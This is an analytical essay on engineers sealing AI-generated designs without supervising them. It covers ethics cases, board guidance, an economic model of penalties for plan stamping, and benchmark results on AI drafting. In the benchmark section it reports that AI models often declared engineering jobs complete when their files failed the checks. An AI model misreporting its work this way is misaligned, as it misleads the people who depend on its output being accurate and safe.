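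The NTSB recommended that Florida require reviewers to check the calculations for every node, and to show a letter proving they are qualified before they seal anything. A clerk can easily enforce the second requirement by asking for the letter. The requirement to check every node makes it harder to leave out the nodes and call the review complete, but somebody still has to look at the reviewer's calculations. Louis Berger had already certified that it complied with rules requiring it to consider the stages of construction, though it had not considered them.

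## AI-generated designs under the existing rules

NSPE's Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns an environmental engineer who used AI software on two jobs for the same client. One was a report on a groundwater contaminant, with an analysis of monitoring data from a site the engineer had observed for over a year. The other was plans and specifications for changing the groundwater infrastructure there. The engineer had strong technical skills but was less confident about writing, and the mentor who used to check the engineer's drafts had retired.

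The engineer gave the software the client's information, refined the request a few times and received a draft report. The engineer then checked its key facts against journal articles, searched for published text that matched its wording, and made small changes. The report went to the client marked as a draft, but with the engineer's seal on it.

An engineer used an AI drafting tool for the first time to produce plans, gave them a cursory review, and adjusted a few things to suit the site. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

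The Board of Ethical Review decided that the report had stayed under the engineer's direction and control, because the engineer had reviewed it about as thoroughly as an intern's draft. It still called the report only partly ethical, since the engineer had uploaded the client's private information without permission and had omitted technical citations. Using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself. But the panel concluded that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge over them, and that this was unethical. (The panel treated the plans as sealed, though the facts mention a seal only on the report.)

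The two jobs differed almost entirely in how the engineer checked the software's output. In both, the engineer collected the client's information, gave it to the software and looked at the result afterwards. The panel also quoted NSPE's position statement, which rules out a seal based on later review alone. A strict reading of that statement could have counted against the report as well. The engineer may have written part of the data analysis, since the client thought the report read as if two people had written it, but the panel did not rely on this.

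According to the panel, an engineer using the software properly must both direct it and review its work, as with an intern. The engineer must set guidelines and constraints, challenge the software's recommendations, and understand the result before accepting it.

The opinion is inconsistent on disclosure. The panel wrote in its discussion that AI had fundamentally shaped both documents, "warranting disclosure" under the code's rule on giving credit, but it concluded that there was no professional or ethical duty to tell the client unless the contract required it. It merely advised engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role in the final product.

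### Highways on a CD-ROM

The panel also revisited Case 98-3, about a design program sold on CD-ROM. According to the advertisement, engineers could design any construction project by pointing and clicking, whatever their experience. Those who had never designed a highway were told, "No problem. Just point to the 'Highways' window and click." An engineer ordered the disc and began offering facilities design and construction services, despite having no experience with that work or the software.

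The panel found this unethical. It wrote that technology must never replace engineering judgment, but did not object to the program itself. NSPE's panel was less critical of the engineer in Case 24-2, whom it accepted as competent in the field and faulted only for their oversight of the plans.

The limit in Case 98-3 is probably the easiest for a licensing board to apply to AI, because a board can check an engineer's education and past projects without finding out how the software produced a drawing. Deciding what a competent engineer must do with an AI system before sealing the result is much harder, and depends partly on how the board classifies the system.

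### A tool, a subordinate or an outside author

The panel asked whether AI was just another tool for engineers or "something more", but did not fully answer the question. It concluded that AI should be treated like other design software when it comes to disclosure. It compared AI to an intern when discussing supervision, and to a contributor whose work deserves acknowledgement when discussing credit.

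The table applies these comparisons to a steel frame for a garage opening. The answers are inferences from rules written with human designers in mind, so a board could disagree.

| How the board classifies the AI system | Seal under an involvement rule | Seal under New York's review rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Proper if the engineer made or approved the engineering decisions | Probably proper without a written evaluation, as the engineer's own work |
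| Subordinate | Proper if the engineer directed the work in stages and reviewed the result | Proper, but probably with a written evaluation, because the system is not an employee |
| Outside author | Improper unless the engineer redoes the design | Proper after a thorough written evaluation |

**AI as a tool.** If an AI system is a tool, the person using it has prepared the drawings. This fits an engineer who chooses the frame's layout and loads and uses the software to calculate a column size. It fits less well when the engineer enters the width of the opening and the address, and the software determines the bracing, columns and connections. California would still require the engineer to make those decisions or to review and approve them.

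Calling AI a tool could also create a loophole. Under a definition of plan stamping like Hawaii's, an engineer who typed a one-line request could claim to have prepared the drawings. If a board accepted this claim, sealing an AI design without reading it might not count as plan stamping. The board could still charge the engineer with negligence, but that is easier to prove when the design has a defect. In New York, the engineer might avoid having to write the evaluation required for plans drawn by a person the engineer did not supervise.

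The loophole would not help an unlicensed designer who uses the same software, because the drawings would be the designer's work. An engineer asked to seal them would face the usual restrictions on sealing an unlicensed person's plans.

An engineer can direct an AI system much as they would direct a drafter. For the garage frame, the engineer could ask for three ways to brace the wall, reject two, and set the earthquake force before asking for column sizes. This should satisfy the NCEES conditions if the client had hired the engineer and the engineer reviewed the final drawings. It could leave better evidence than supervising a person, because a saved and dated exchange would show which alternatives the engineer considered and when.

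The comparison with a drafter has limits, though. Florida expects engineers to know the technical abilities of the people doing the work. An engineer may learn a drafter's weak points over several years, but a software update can change an AI system's overnight. Some rules also refer specifically to employees. North Carolina's board dropped that requirement in 2024, which makes its rule easier to apply to software.

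An involvement rule also assumes that a design takes long enough for somebody to supervise it. If a system returns the whole frame in response to one request, the engineer has no work in progress to examine. The engineer can create some by dividing the job into stages. An engineer might instead wait for the finished set, ask for one correction and claim to have had input before completion. Case 19-11, on the manufactured alarm cabinet, suggests that this is not enough, because asking for a change did not count as controlling it.

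**AI as an outside author.** An engineer who first sees the frame as a finished set of drawings is reviewing somebody else's design, or something very like it. A rule that requires involvement in the design doesn't allow a seal based on that review. The rules for successor engineers don't help much either. Florida's covers plans that another engineer has sealed, and an AI system has no seal. The engineer would generally have to repeat the design process, though Hawaii would accept a substantial recalculation.

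States with review rules would differ on whether those rules cover an AI-generated design. New York's rule could cover one, since the original author needs no licence there. Utah's might cover one if a person exempt from licensing had used the AI system. Alabama's would not, and in New Mexico a review alone would not be enough.

Utah also requires the reviewing engineer to make corrections before submitting final plans to a building official, or to a client who could reasonably consider the plans complete, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. An engineer there could not leave the client to find missing safety features, as the client did in Case 24-2, unless the plans were clearly preliminary.

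In a separate position statement, NSPE calls for people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. That would not supply the missing licensed author, because even a licensed developer would not have designed this particular frame. MiTek's engineers can claim to have designed a truss because they run the calculation for that truss themselves. Somebody who wrote the program two years earlier did no such calculation for the garage.

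None of the three classifications fits every use of AI. An engineer might use the same system to calculate one beam, develop a frame in stages, or generate a complete house design. A board would do better to classify how the engineer used the system than to classify the software. It could then ask the questions it already asks about human assistants, such as who chose the bracing and when the engineer approved it. This would also close the loophole, since running the software would count as preparing the design only if the engineer had made or approved the decisions in it.

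### What boards and professional bodies now advise

Most current guidance describes AI as a tool, but some of it requires the kind of oversight that engineers give subordinates. The clearest example of the tool approach is the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024). After many inquiries from licensees, the board decided its existing rules were adequate. It defined AI software as a program capable of complex tasks like "learning, decision making, and problem solving", then treated it like any other software tool. Engineers may use it if they oversee it, review the outputs, stay within their competence and protect clients' data.

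That letter doesn't replace the rest of the Texas rules, although an engineer who read only the letter might conclude that reviewing finished drawings is enough. PDH-Pro's count of recent cases suggests that the board does punish engineers for sealing work they did not supervise.

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) comes much closer to treating AI as a subordinate in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. The guidelines apply the state's involvement rule directly, so the engineer must supervise the work in progress as well as the final product. The engineer may give the software only data that a licensee has verified as accurate and complete, and must keep records of the inputs, outputs and checks.

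A month after North Carolina approved its guidelines, NCEES adopted a position statement on AI at its annual meeting, according to its newsletter (NCEES, 2025). NCEES's *Minutes and Reference Material* (2025) records that delegates from 67 of its 69 member boards attended and that workshops dealt partly with AI. The statement makes licensees responsible for AI outputs and requires independent checks "before implementation" but, like California's rule, doesn't specify when implementation happens. In it, NCEES also asks the boards to write their own guidelines or rules.

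The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to its licensees in January 2026. Its covering letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), notes that the statement is not part of Idaho law or rules. The board said it was sharing the statement because engineers and surveyors across the country were noticeably increasing their use of AI to generate plans and technical analyses.

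The council does not seem to have planned anything further on AI for its next meeting, in August 2026. NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) lists 96 motions, and none of their titles mentions AI, although delegates could propose new business at the meeting. One motion concerns text that would define a seal as representing that the professional is "in responsible control of the sealed document". NCEES gives clarity as the reason, so the change is probably not about AI. But a reviewer could claim control of a finished document more easily than control of the design work behind it, so the wording could matter if states adopted it. The motion would only refer the text to a committee and would not change the model law.

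Architects have had similar advice since 2024. About 150 members of licensing boards attended an NCARB workshop on AI that June and disagreed on how regulators should respond. The resulting statement, printed in Building Enclosure's *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture* (2024), calls AI a tool and keeps the architect in responsible control. NCARB also planned to reassess whether its definition of responsible control adequately covers AI, and to study whether architects should declare its use. The American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a policy in July 2024 that likewise rules out replacing a licensed engineer's judgment with AI (ASCE, 2024).

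The most detailed guidance comes from Canada, where PEGNL, the engineering regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, approved its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* in May 2026. It requires engineers to test an AI tool on problems with known answers, and to look for conditions in which it fails, before relying on it. They must also verify its designs and calculations independently, by traditional methods or professional judgment. For high-risk work such as structural design, the guideline requires safeguards, for example compulsory professional review or manual checks.

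The regulator concedes that fully verifying a tool based on a large language model may be impractical because its users cannot inspect its internal logic, so the guideline calls for more human review. This is reasonable for the garage frame, because an engineer can work out whether a column is strong enough without knowing how the software selected it. Testing the tool is still useful because it shows where the tool tends to go wrong, and so which parts of the frame to check most carefully.

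| Body | Status of its text | What the engineer must do | Telling the client about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors | Advisory letter on existing rules | Oversee the software and review its outputs | Not covered |
| North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors | Guidelines applying a binding rule | Control the work as it develops and be able to reproduce the output | Not covered |
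| NCEES | Position statement with no legal force of its own | Oversee critical processes and check outputs independently | Not covered |
| PEGNL | Guideline whose breach can lead to discipline | Verify outputs and record the tool, its version and the checks | Required if AI materially influenced the work |

PEGNL's disclosure requirement goes further than the panel's conclusion in Case 24-2. Engineers must disclose AI use to regulators and other stakeholders as well as clients, and professional documents must refer to the AI tools and the steps taken to verify the results. This could make plan stamping a little easier to detect, because a building official who reads that AI produced the connections can ask how the engineer checked them. However, an engineer who hasn't checked the results has a reason not to disclose that AI was used.

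In the UK, CIBSE, the professional body for building-services engineers, has published a position statement on AI, as Traviss (2026) reported on November 9 in *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering*. CIBSE's summary combines support for innovation with professional accountability, human judgement and building safety, much the same principles as the American statements. Chartered surveyors already have a stronger document, a professional standard on AI from their international body, RICS (2026), which took effect for all members and regulated firms on March 9, 2026.

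### Reproducing a design without AI

Unlike the other texts, North Carolina's guidelines require an engineer who uses AI to "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". A competent structural engineer should have little trouble doing this for the garage frame, because it has only a few members and the engineer could size them with ordinary software or by hand.

The demand is less clear for a large building. Taken literally, it would be almost impossible to meet, because two good engineers with the same site and brief would not draw the same building. Nobody could expect an engineer to recreate a generated one sheet by sheet. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors may have been thinking mainly of calculations, since it also wants licensees to be able to understand and replicate the results.

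Repeating the calculations is more realistic, because the engineer may still use conventional software. The engineer could build a separate computer model of the structure, calculate the forces in the main members, and compare them with the AI system's figures. Checking connections and other details would take longer. If a large design had 1,500 of them and each needed ten minutes, the work would take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks.

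The guidelines require the engineer to be capable of this work, though, not to do all of it. That makes the requirement achievable but rather weak. It excludes an engineer who could never have designed the building, much as Case 98-3 does. But an engineer who could recalculate every connection in six weeks meets it even if they spend only an afternoon on the drawings, so it does not limit how many designs they can seal.

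The engineer may also be unable to reproduce the choice of layout. An AI system could compare thousands of layouts and present only one. The engineer can show that this layout is safe without repeating the search, but may not be able to explain why it was better than the others. This could be a problem in California and Florida, whose rules count the choice between alternatives as an engineering decision.

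Requiring engineers to work without AI would be more useful as a test than as a general condition. An investigator could pick ten connections from the drawings and ask the engineer to work them out without AI. This might take a day or two, and the engineer could not prepare just by reading the finished sheets. The sample would have to include unusual and difficult connections. The Florida International University bridge failed at a node that its reviewer had not analysed. A perfect score would show only that the engineer understood the design, so the investigator would still need dated records to show that the engineer was involved while it was being developed.

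It is also uncertain whether the board could discipline someone just for failing to reproduce the output. That demand appears in the guidelines, but not in the parts they quote from the binding rule, which requires a licensee to be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. An engineer could argue that a board cannot add a duty through guidelines. The board could reply that someone who cannot reproduce a calculation lacks the "full professional knowledge" that the rule requires.

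### How an AI case might reach a licensing board

It isn't clear whether any board has disciplined an engineer or architect over AI-generated drawings. The solar orders from Minnesota and Ontario concerned drawings by an engineer's office and an installer. Many boards publish summaries too short to show how the drawings were made, so an AI case could appear in the published record as ordinary negligence or improper use of a seal.

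If the client in Case 24-2 had complained to a licensing board instead of sending the plans back, the complaint would probably have been about the dimensions and the missing safety features, since the client could see those. A consultant could have confirmed both from the drawings, and the board could have charged negligence without learning that the engineer had used AI.

If the board wanted to prove a lack of responsible charge, it would have no drafter to interview and would need the engineer's account history, the requests to the software and the successive versions of the plans. These could be very good evidence, because an engineer would struggle to explain a record showing one request, one finished set of plans and a seal ten minutes later. But the engineer might have deleted the history or never saved it. North Carolina's guidelines deal with this by requiring engineers to keep the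 inputs and outputs, and the state's rule puts the burden of proof on the engineer.

In Newfoundland and Labrador, the committee that handles complaints will consider how the engineer chose the tool, checked its results and disclosed its use. PEGNL also says that engineers remain fully responsible for their results and cannot blame the software in disciplinary proceedings.

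## Supervision time, stamp prices and expected penalties: a worked example

An engineer might need 20 hours to properly supervise the design of one small building. In the same time, the engineer could look over 120 finished designs for ten minutes each and seal them all. Whether that is more profitable depends on the price of a seal, the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught. A simple model can compare these, using published figures where they exist and assumptions elsewhere.

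### How many designs engineers can handle

Assume an engineer has 1,600 hours a year for design work (40 weeks of 40 hours) and spends the rest of the year on clients, administration and holidays. The number of designs per year is 1,600 divided by the hours spent on each.

The figure of 20 hours to supervise a design is also an assumption. HomeAdvisor's *How Much Does a Structural Engineer Cost in 2025?* estimates that a drafter needs 15 to 40 hours to draw plans for a three-bedroom house. An engineer directing the work would not have to be there for all of it. Many jobs are also much smaller. Engineering Express' *How We Determine Site-Specific Project Design Fees* gives an average fee of just over $1,200 in 2024, excluding the extremes. The firm's *Fee Schedule* for 2025 and 2026 lists a blended rate of $250 an hour, which covers the engineer, designer, drafter and administration. If the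 2024 rate was similar, the average job took about five hours of combined staff time. An engineer who spent five hours on each design could handle 320 a year instead of 80.

To scale this up, we need the number of licensed engineers. NCEES's *Squared* (2026) counts 1,021,124 engineering licences in 2025, but an engineer licensed in five states appears five times. Its count of 537,991 resident licensees reduces this double counting but is still too high, because eleven states and the US Virgin Islands did not separate residents from non-residents, and the national figure treats all 174,254 of their licences as resident. Everywhere else, residents hold 43% of the licences. If the same share applies in those twelve jurisdictions, the country has about 440,000 licensed engineers.

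Most of them don't design building structures. In fiscal 2025, 14% of the people who took the professional engineering exam chose its civil structural version. Illinois licenses structural engineers separately, and they make up 9% of its resident engineers. Applied nationally, these shares would give 62,000 and 41,000 structural engineers. Some of them design bridges or work for the government. According to O*NET OnLine's *Industries*, 54% of civil engineers and those in closely related occupations work in professional and technical services, which would reduce the 62,000 to about 33,000. The table uses 40,000.

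| Time on each design | Designs a year, one engineer | Designs a year, 40,000 engineers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours (supervision) | 80 | 3.2 million |
| 2 hours (review) | 800 | 32 million |
| 10 minutes (a glance) | 9,600 | 384 million |

The last column covers only structural work. Electrical engineers, mechanical engineers and architects also seal building plans. The magazine Architect reports 123,398 architects in 2025.

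A national total can also hide local shortages, which may have contributed to Japan's delays in 2007. Wyoming has 1,173 resident engineers. If one in eleven does structural work, as in the national estimate, those engineers could supervise about 8,500 designs a year in total, and the state would need out-of-state engineers for the rest. Wyoming has 7,657 non-resident licensees, but their hours are already counted in other states' capacity.

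The supply of engineers changes slowly. The number of licences rose by 20% between 2015 and 2025, according to NCEES. If the number of designs doubled in a few years, engineers would have to handle most of the increase by spending less time on each one.

### What a seal sells for

The clearest prices are for rooftop solar. HPH Energy's *Add-Ons, PE Stamps & Engineering Coordination* lists structural and electrical stamps at $145 each, or $245 for both. The structural stamp costs $425 in places such as Chicago and Miami-Dade, or wherever the local authority wants custom engineering analysis. Restamping a design costs half the original price. US Solar Supplier's *Add On* lists a stamp at $175 with the company's own set of plans, and reach.dog's *Electrical Engineer Review & Stamp for Solar Plan Sets* costs $375.

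These prices don't show that anyone is plan stamping. At Engineering Express's hourly rate, $145 pays for only 35 minutes. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) puts civil engineers' median pay at $48.48 an hour, so an engineer working from home with few overheads could spend three hours on a simple roof and still earn a normal wage. The prices are still much lower than those for ordinary engineering. Thumbtack's *How much do structural engineers cost?* (2026) reports that most people pay around $965 for a structural engineer. Engineering Express has never taken on a site-specific project from scratch for less than $400, because a smaller fee is "not worth our time and liability".

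Some sellers may not be engineers. An NCEES committee reported in 2026 that many state boards were seeing more alleged sealing fraud, and that some online brokers' customers received work with fake seals. A Fiverr listing, *I will write a structural engineer letter for solar panels roof installation*, offers sealed letters for all fifty states, based on photographs, in two to three business days. The seller claims to be a licensed engineer and may well be one, but another listing, *I will structural plan review pe stamp for city permit*, carries a notice that Fiverr does not screen freelancers in that category. If forgers push prices down, a real engineer willing to stamp plans could probably charge more than the cheapest advertised prices.

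### When stamping stops paying

The model compares two licensed engineers who seal finished plans after a ten-minute glance. One sells a single seal each month. The other sells 50 a month, about the number of homes that the solar company in the forum post expected to need . The other assumptions are:

- The engineer receives the full $145 for each seal, although a broker would normally take a share.
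- The engineer could have earned $50 an hour doing something else, so ten minutes costs about $8 and each seal brings in a profit of about $137.
- A disciplined engineer pays $4,000 in investigation costs, roughly the middle of the range in the Florida negligence cases.
- The engineer keeps the money from the seals after being disciplined.

The first engineer therefore gains $1,640 a year and the second $82,000. The expected penalty is the chance of discipline for a year's stamping multiplied by the total of the fine, the costs and any lost earnings. Stamping stops paying when the expected penalty equals the gain:

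break-even chance = yearly gain ÷ (fine + costs + lost earnings)

With Florida's minimum fine of $1,000 for a first violation, the total penalty is $5,000. For the engineer who sells one seal a month, the break-even chance is $1,640 divided by $5,000, or 33%. For the other engineer it is 1,640%, so stamping is profitable even if discipline is certain. That engineer would earn back the penalty with 37 seals, in less than a month.

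A suspension costs much more than the fine, but how much more depends on what work the engineer can do without a licence. *Civil Engineering Salary Growth Outpaces Overall Workforce According to New Report* (Construction Equipment Guide, 2025), which summarises an American Society of Civil Engineers survey, reports that licensed engineers earn $40,000 more than others. An engineer who spent the suspension working under somebody else's licence might lose about that much. The real loss could be smaller, since licensed engineers are probably also older and more senior. An engineer who could find no work would lose a full year's pay. The median for civil engineers is $100,840, according to Wagedex, a website that republishes the official wage data.

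| Penalty | Break-even chance, 12 seals a year | Break-even chance, 600 seals a year |
|---|---|---|
| One $1,000 fine | 33% | Pays even if discipline is certain |
| $1,000 fine for every document | 10% | 14% |
| $2,500 fine and a year's suspension, losing $40,000 | 3.5% | Pays even if discipline is certain |
| $2,500 fine and a year's suspension, losing $100,840 | 1.5% | 76% |
| The same suspension, plus civil claims averaging $100 per seal | 0.4% | 20% |

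All five rows include the $4,000 in costs. The civil claims in the last row are an assumption explained below.

A fixed penalty deters an engineer who sells a few seals much more than one who sells many, because only the gain grows with each seal. Fining the engineer for each document removes most of this difference. At $1,000 per document, the break-even chance stays near 14% even for an engineer who glances at 9,600 designs a year.

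But the fine grows with the number of documents the board can prove, which may be far fewer than the number sealed. Even if discipline were certain, the board would have to prove 78 separate counts to take away the larger engineer's profit for one year. If it proved ten, the engineer would pay $14,000 and keep $68,000. Florida's *Disciplinary Guidelines; Range of Penalties; Aggravating and Mitigating Circumstances* gives the board some flexibility, since its ranges assume a single count and it allows a higher penalty for further counts. It also lists "the deterrent effect of the penalty" among the reasons for going above the maximum.

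Actual penalties have been closer to the top row than to the second. The Maryland Department of Labor lists a $5,000 penalty for one engineer's sealing, which may or may not have been plan stamping. That equals the profit on 37 seals. The three-week suspension in Ontario would cost an engineer earning the median American wage about $5,800, or the profit on 43 seals.

The engineer who sells more seals is also more likely to get caught, because each seal is another chance for a complaint. If each seal has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of leading to discipline, the chance over a year is about 1.2% for 12 seals and 45% for 600. Both are below the break-even chances for a suspension with a full year's lost pay, so stamping would still be profitable for both engineers, though only just for the one who sells 12.

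Delay also benefits the engineer. If a plan-stamping case took twenty months, as the Florida negligence case did, an engineer who kept selling 50 seals a month in the meantime would make another $137,000.

Permanent revocation changes the answer more than any other action a board can take. An engineer with 20 working years left would lose $40,000 a year, or $800,000 before discounting. When that loss is weighed against one year's profit from 600 seals, the break-even chance falls to about 10%. Florida normally reserves permanent revocation for a third violation, so a first-time offender would have little reason to expect it.

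The actual chance of discipline is unknown, but licence counts can be used to estimate how many disciplinary orders a given chance would produce. Florida has 49,791 engineering licences. If one licensee in a hundred sold one improper seal a month, and each had a 1.5% chance of discipline per year, there would be seven or eight orders a year. If only 50 engineers did so, there would be fewer than one. The few plan-stamping complaints found in Florida, none of which had led to discipline, are far fewer than expected in the first case but unsurprising in the second.

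### Adding civil liability

A homeowner who sues can recover losses that a licensing board cannot award. The engineer's expected cost is the chance that a claim arises because nobody supervised the design, multiplied by the amount the engineer would have to pay. No published figure gives this chance for plan-stamped drawings. The last row of the table uses an assumed rate of one $100,000 claim per 1,000 seals, or $100 per seal, which reduces the profit on each from $137 to $37.

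At that rate, the higher-volume engineer still makes $22,000 a year before any penalty, and one $1,000 fine plus costs would not change the decision. But if one seal in 730 led to a $100,000 claim, the profit would disappear on average, even if the board took no action. Civil liability can therefore deter more strongly than the smaller fines, and it grows with the number of seals. The homeowner would normally have to prove that the design was faulty and caused a loss, but not how long the engineer looked at the drawings.

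This deterrent is weakest for designs that are usually sound. If an unlicensed designer has drawn the same simple roof hundreds of times, claims may be very rare whether or not an engineer supervises. Insurance weakens the deterrent further by paying most of a claim, although the insurer might then raise the engineer's premium or refuse to renew the policy. An engineer without insurance could lose clients who insist on it, including those who had never bought an unsupervised seal.

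### Why most engineers may comply anyway

The model, taken literally, predicts that an engineer with enough customers would sell hundreds of unsupervised seals unless the expected penalty was severe. It assigns no value to honesty. An engineer who would need more than $137 to falsely certify a drawing won't do it at these prices, even with no chance of discipline. Many engineers presumably never make the calculation.

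None of the engineers who replied to Arias named a price for stamping the solar company's plans. One, who had held licences in five states, wrote that none of them allowed the sale of a stamp. Another thought that liability "should cause lots of hesitation". Others believed that an engineer could seal other people's drawings after reviewing them, which some states do allow. A plan stamper would not advertise on a public forum, so the thread is better evidence of what engineers consider respectable than of what they do in private.

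Many engineers also have little to gain from plan stamping. The model gives the engineer the whole $145, but a salaried employee may get no extra pay for an extra seal. An engineer on 5% of billings, like the part-time engineer in Case 97-1, would receive $7.25. For 600 seals a year, that is $4,350, which a 4% chance of losing a full year's pay to a suspension would cancel out. The employer would keep most of the money even though the employee's licence would be at risk. Having so little to gain can protect the public when employees are free to refuse, but not when they could lose their jobs for refusing.

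A damaged reputation can outlast a suspension because clients and employers can still read the published order. This matters more to an engineer with a long career ahead and a good name among local builders than to one close to retirement who sells seals online to strangers.

Even if almost all engineers are honest, the few who aren't could improperly seal many designs, because plan stamping takes so little time. If only one in 1,000 of the 40,000 structural engineers stamped plans full time, those 40 people could seal 384,000 designs a year, provided they found enough buyers. Properly supervising that many designs would take 4,800 engineers.

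## Whether AI will multiply plan stamping

Forty full-time plan stampers would need a great many customers. AI could create them, because a contractor who can't draw a house can now ask a program for a full set of plans and then look for an engineer to seal it. The argument that this will increase plan stamping has four premises:

1. AI makes designs cheap to produce.
2. The time an engineer needs to supervise a design does not fall as fast.
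3. A seal does not show whether the engineer supervised the work.
4. Boards rarely detect engineers who did not.

If all four are true, engineers will probably seal more designs they did not supervise. But this also depends on enough people wanting seals for designs they already have, and enough engineers being willing to sell them.

### How well AI designs

The broadest evidence on the first premise comes from freelance work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed in fields such as architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Evaluators compared each AI system's version with the human one and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported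 on its *Claude Fable 5.2* page that the model succeeded on 41.3%, about twice the 20.8% of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

These figures combine all fields, so the rate for architecture could be quite different. The index also leaves out projects that involve dealing with other people, such as a client who keeps changing the brief. A client's approval is poor evidence that a beam is strong enough, but it is close to the right test for plan stamping, because a homeowner who likes the drawings and can't judge the beams may well look for someone to seal the design.

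Tests on engineering drawings give more mixed results. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used drawings from real infrastructure projects and compared the models' work with the designers' own files. GPT-6 Astra was the best model overall.

| What GPT-6 Astra had to do | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Answer questions about a single sheet | 93.3 |
| Redraw a printed sheet with the lines in the right places | 95.5 |
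| Also put those lines on the right layers of the file | 59.9 |
| Work out the values that change when a dimension changes | 47.9 |

The tasks in the last row are the closest to design. In each of the 19 tasks, the model received an existing sheet and a change, such as a wider slab, and had to update the number, length and total quantity of the reinforcing bars. The model's sheets matched the designers' files less closely than the original sheets would have if left unchanged.

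In one task the model had to lengthen a bar in a bridge support. It updated several values correctly but made another bar 7,902 mm long instead of 8,712 mm and left a third bar unchanged, so all the totals were wrong. A bar that is 9% too short looks normal on a drawing. In Stewart's simulation of concrete design, the designer rechecked a beam's depth only when it was more than 50% off, and an engineer who spends ten minutes on a sheet would probably do no better.

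Zheng and colleagues did not check whether any of the designs would stand up. Their results also go out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, answered only 72.2% of the single-sheet questions. In *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a harder test of large drawings, the same model had the best score, 52.65%, and got 48.89% on the architectural sheets. *LED-BENCH* did not include GPT-6, so its scores probably understate what the newest models can do.

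Some weaknesses may last longer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. Models that scored well on a single try were substantially less reliable when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The questions weren't about engineering, but a set of house plans has hundreds of dimensions, and a model that is usually right will still get some of them wrong.

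Models can also present bad work as finished. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on professional engineering software, and the best scored 44.7 out of 100. Most failed runs either reached the step limit or ended with the model declaring the job complete when its files did not pass the checks.

AI can cheaply produce designs that look complete, but it is less reliable at producing correct ones. The first premise is already mostly true, because a customer only needs a design that looks finished to start seeking an engineer or architect to seal it.

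### Whether supervision gets faster too

The second premise is probably true but matters less than it seems, because AI may also reduce the hours an engineer saves by skipping supervision.

Suppose proper supervision of a simple solar roof takes three hours and the engineer could earn $50 an hour elsewhere. Only glancing at the plans for ten minutes saves the engineer about $142. If AI tools cut proper supervision to one hour, a glance saves the engineer only about $42. The engineer would have to stamp more than three times as many plans to gain as much as before, even if AI had cut the cost of drawing the plans by 99%.

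The best reason to doubt that AI will multiply plan stamping is that it could also make legitimate design work cheaper. An engineer could design a steel garage frame with an AI system in stages, choosing the bracing and loads along the way, and lawfully seal the result. If that takes an hour or two, it might cost little more than a stamp on somebody else's drawings, and the homeowner would have less reason to buy the stamp.

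AI works best for small, standard jobs. If a model gets half of the changed values wrong, as in the reinforcement tasks, the engineer has to recheck everything that depends on them. AI doesn't make site visits or conversations with the client much shorter either. For a larger building, supervision could still take days while AI produces a finished set of drawings in an hour, and the designer will be waiting for the seal.

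### What a building official could notice

A seal looks the same whether or not the engineer supervised the work, so the third premise is the least doubtful of the four. AI also weakens other evidence of supervision. An official might once have been reassured by early sketches, a revision history or a detailed letter explaining the design, because these took time to produce. A language model can now generate them in minutes.

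The same is true of the written evaluation that New York requires from an engineer who seals another person's work. In *Reilly v. Board of Regents*, the engineer lost because he had prepared one evaluation for two sets of drawings. Today he could use AI to generate the second almost immediately, complete with code references.

The fourth premise has weaker support, because the small number of published plan-stamping cases could also mean that the practice is rare. Counting seals could improve detection. According to a disciplinary order from the US patent office (USPTO), one practitioner became co-practitioner of record on thousands of patent applications between December 2014 and November 2022. In late 2023 the office issued orders to show cause in 456 of those applications and terminated the proceedings.

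The patent office receives every application, so it can search for all those filed under one name. Building plans go to many separate local departments, so an engineer who seals ten designs a day for 50 cities may look ordinary in each. A state could solve this fairly cheaply by requiring every seal to carry a serial number from a central register. Truss companies already number their drawings. The register would give a board some idea of whom to ask, though it would not prove that anyone had failed to supervise a design.

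### If the AI designs are safer

More plan stamping might do no harm. Drafters with little engineering training now design many small buildings, and an AI system connected to good structural software might make fewer dangerous mistakes than they do. Maxfield's girder truss was inadequate because a technician had chosen the wrong type of adjoining truss. A program that designed the whole roof at once might have avoided that mistake.

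This is a serious objection to rules that treat every unsupervised seal as equally bad, but a poor reason to expect fewer such seals. If the designs rarely fail, homeowners rarely complain or sue, and stamping becomes safer for the engineer as well as the public.

AI designs could be safe on average and still carry a new kind of risk. Thousands of contractors using the same system may all get the same mistake, instead of the varied mistakes of many drafters. If the system used too low a snow load for one mountain county, every roof it designed there could be too weak, and nobody would know until a heavy winter. An engineer who knew the county and checked the loads would probably catch the error on the first roof.

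### Supervision logs

Saved exchanges with an AI system could show whether an engineer directed a design or just sealed it, but only if the log is the engineer's own. In a typical plan-stamping case, the contractor or unlicensed designer generates the drawings and sends them to the engineer, who never uses the AI system, so the useful record is in the designer's account. The engineer may have no log, but that alone proves nothing, because an engineer who spent six hours working through printed sheets with a calculator would not have one either.

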